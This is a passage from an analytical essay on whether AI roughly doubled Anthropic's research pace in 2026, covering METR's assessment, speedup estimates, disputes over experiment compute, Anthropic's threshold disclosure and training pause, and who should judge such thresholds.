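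It is also unclear how much of the acceleration will last. The data from public models alone could reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models make this explanation much less convincing. A jump followed by somewhat faster progress is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user fits a jump at Mythos together with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which would be a real acceleration but below Anthropic's threshold.

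The measurements alone therefore can't show whether progress has doubled. After also considering interviews and internal data, most of METR's team concluded that it probably had for well-specified tasks. The table separates the measurements from the judgements.

| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index compared with its earlier pace | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Measured from benchmark scores |
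| The same under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Measured, but analysts must choose the method |
| The same with all developers included | 1.4 times | Measured from benchmark scores |
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times | Judged from public and private evidence |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Judged, with substantial uncertainty |

The 80% figure matters because the threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI added 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how one reads the condition about causes. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met the threshold, since the overall pace of progress had doubled and AI was probably the main reason.

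The choice of comparison period could also change the answer. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, as METR considered possible, comparing recent progress with a faster period would give a smaller acceleration.

Readers can't check the judgements because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, before AI became the main cause.

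METR's estimate was much higher than at least one careful forecaster had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The gap may show that judgement from outside the companies is lagging behind events, but METR's estimate can't be used to reliably correct such forecasts until other evaluators have seen the same data.

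### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates this speedup in three steps.

The first step separates improvements in software, such as better algorithms and training methods, from growth in the computing power used for training. Suppose software normally accounts for a share a of progress. To double overall progress without extra growth in training compute, software progress has to become faster by a factor of

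(1 + a)/a

This figure is 3 if software accounts for half of normal progress, and 2.5 if it accounts for two thirds. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

The second step separates researchers' work from the computing power they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter about equally, so software progress is proportional to

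√(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power follows its usual trend, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in software. A two- to threefold speed-up therefore requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the required speed-up might be about tenfold. She compares it to giving every researcher ten days to work, think and read for each day that passes outside.

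In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. Earlier answers were much lower; a post in *wunan's shortform* on LessWrong quotes a median speedup of 2 times and a mean of over 3 among heavy users of Opus 4.5.

The match between 10 and 12 only weakly supports either number. Cotra's range already runs from 4 to 9 before the third step, and squaring enlarges any error from the previous step. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The respondents were also describing their own work, and someone who saves a week on one task may still spend as long as before waiting for results or deciding what to do next. Tadepalli, for example, wrote a review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, but he doesn't think AI makes all his work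 five times faster.

He also suspects that asking for a multiple encourages high answers. People who say they are 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive, although the two mean the same thing. Trade-off questions, like those in the OpenAI survey he prefers, avoid this problem.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a genuine fourfold increase in researchers' speed would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt thought such an increase very unlikely at the time, but if he had believed it, he would have moved his median date for automated coding from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

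### Computing power for experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that computing power for experiments grew no faster than usual. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But experiments use a separate share of a company's chips, and Tadepalli expects that share to have grown.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's model to estimate the effect. Software progress in that model is proportional to

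labour^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

The table shows how much faster researchers would have to work to make software progress 2.5 times as fast, leaving aside the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

| Computing power for experiments | Required speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|
| On its usual trend | 5.3 times |
| Twice the trend | 3.0 times |
| Four times the trend | 1.7 times |

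Doubling the computing power for experiments nearly halves the speed-up attributable to AI. When Tadepalli assumes that computing power rises in proportion to AI's help, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%, compared with METR's figure of 80%. With that share, if overall progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would have made it less than 1.5 times as fast.

This objection seems stronger to me than the one about staff polls, because it can hold even if no one is wrong about their own experience.

 

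But outsiders can't test it without knowing how Anthropic divided its chips. METR had planned to check how much computing power went to capabilities and how much to safety, but Anthropic ended the check before METR reached a conclusion. The check might not have separated out the computing power used for experiments, but it would have given outsiders some information to start with.

The dispute also affects forecasts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling from extra labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would quickly stop any acceleration. If computing power for experiments also grew, the doubling is much weaker evidence against that view. Davidson thinks such a shortage could still slow progress later. Extra chips also cost money and take time to build, so an acceleration that depends on them can't reinforce itself as easily as one driven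 by AI labour alone.

### Meeting the threshold on expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe the threshold to investors. In early November it warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it filed an amendment stating that it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

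A day earlier, Anthropic had published a document saying it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. But someone who read only the document about the model would have missed the statement about the company's research, which was the more important news.

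The company's expectation was reasonable. Its central estimate had been close to two since the summer, and METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Still, a threshold that counts expectations needs a time limit, because a company that expects AI to double its pace in five years is in a very different position from one that expects it by next spring.

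On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay in training the company's next model. He did so in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up to his September essay calling for slower AI development. The delay was to last six weeks or more, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that anyone who stole the model would need to run it. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He also didn't present it as a consequence of meeting the threshold, so it isn't clear that the threshold had any effect.

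A six-week delay is substantial for Anthropic, whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other companies' work continue in the meantime.

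The forecasters favour a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China, so they were unlikely to consider six weeks enough. Their estimate also measures only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed. The delay could be worthwhile without postponing them at all if better security stops somebody from stealing the model.

### Safeguards without proof in 2025

Companies also acted in 2025 before they were sure of a danger. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and stricter filters to stop it from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these measures but, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice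 cause severe harm.

Both companies applied the safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out the danger. Nine months later, Anthropic used a much more lenient standard for Opus 4.6, accepting answers of "under 50%" as enough to rule out automated research. The consequences of being wrong may explain part of the difference, since filters on biology questions inconvenience a small number of users, while restrictions on AI research would slow the company's own work.

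The 2025 precautions may have come before the danger did, since the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no clear benefit for beginners. Even so, they weren't a mistake, because the companies gained experience with the filters before they had models that needed filtering more.

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other companies. They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

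A forecast of this kind is more useful than a verdict on the latest model, because regulators can prepare for the predicted date and score the forecast afterwards. If Anthropic had published a forecast in February of when the pace of progress would double, everyone could now see how good its judgement was. The main weakness is that each company defines its own tiers, so it can make the next tier easy or hard to reach.

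### Who should judge

Anthropic's staff know more than anyone else about how fast its models are improving, but they have a great deal at stake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as making self-improving AI its core business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed. An announcement that AI is doubling the pace of research could attract both investors and regulators, so the company has reasons to exaggerate or understate the speedup.

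METR is more independent, and the terms of its reviews have improved. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the survey, though it didn't remove anything. In September, METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. By November, METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could remove only non-public information.

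That still leaves METR dependent on the company's goodwill. METR took no payment for the November assessment, but it acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had also discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. These precautions are sensible, but such conflicts will keep arising in a small field where evaluators and companies hire the same people.

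Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason deserves some weight even from people who distrust the first, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the danger that the threshold is meant to detect.

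But it only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors. A government could examine the evidence in confidence, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic offers a voluntary alternative. It plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. It also plans to publish figures on how much research AI does, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its computing power. Several evaluators would help because they could disagree about the same evidence.

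Amodei wants the law to require some of this. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's proposed principles include audits, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI. A speed limit would make the measurement matter much more, since a company just under the limit would have a strong reason to choose the analysis that gives 1.4 instead of 1.9.

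A government that relies on such a threshold should therefore choose the comparison period and the method of analysis before anyone knows the result. The company can supply the data and its own forecast, but people with no stake in the company should decide whether the threshold is met. They would also need the power to require a check like the one that Anthropic dropped, and to treat the threshold as met if the company refuses.
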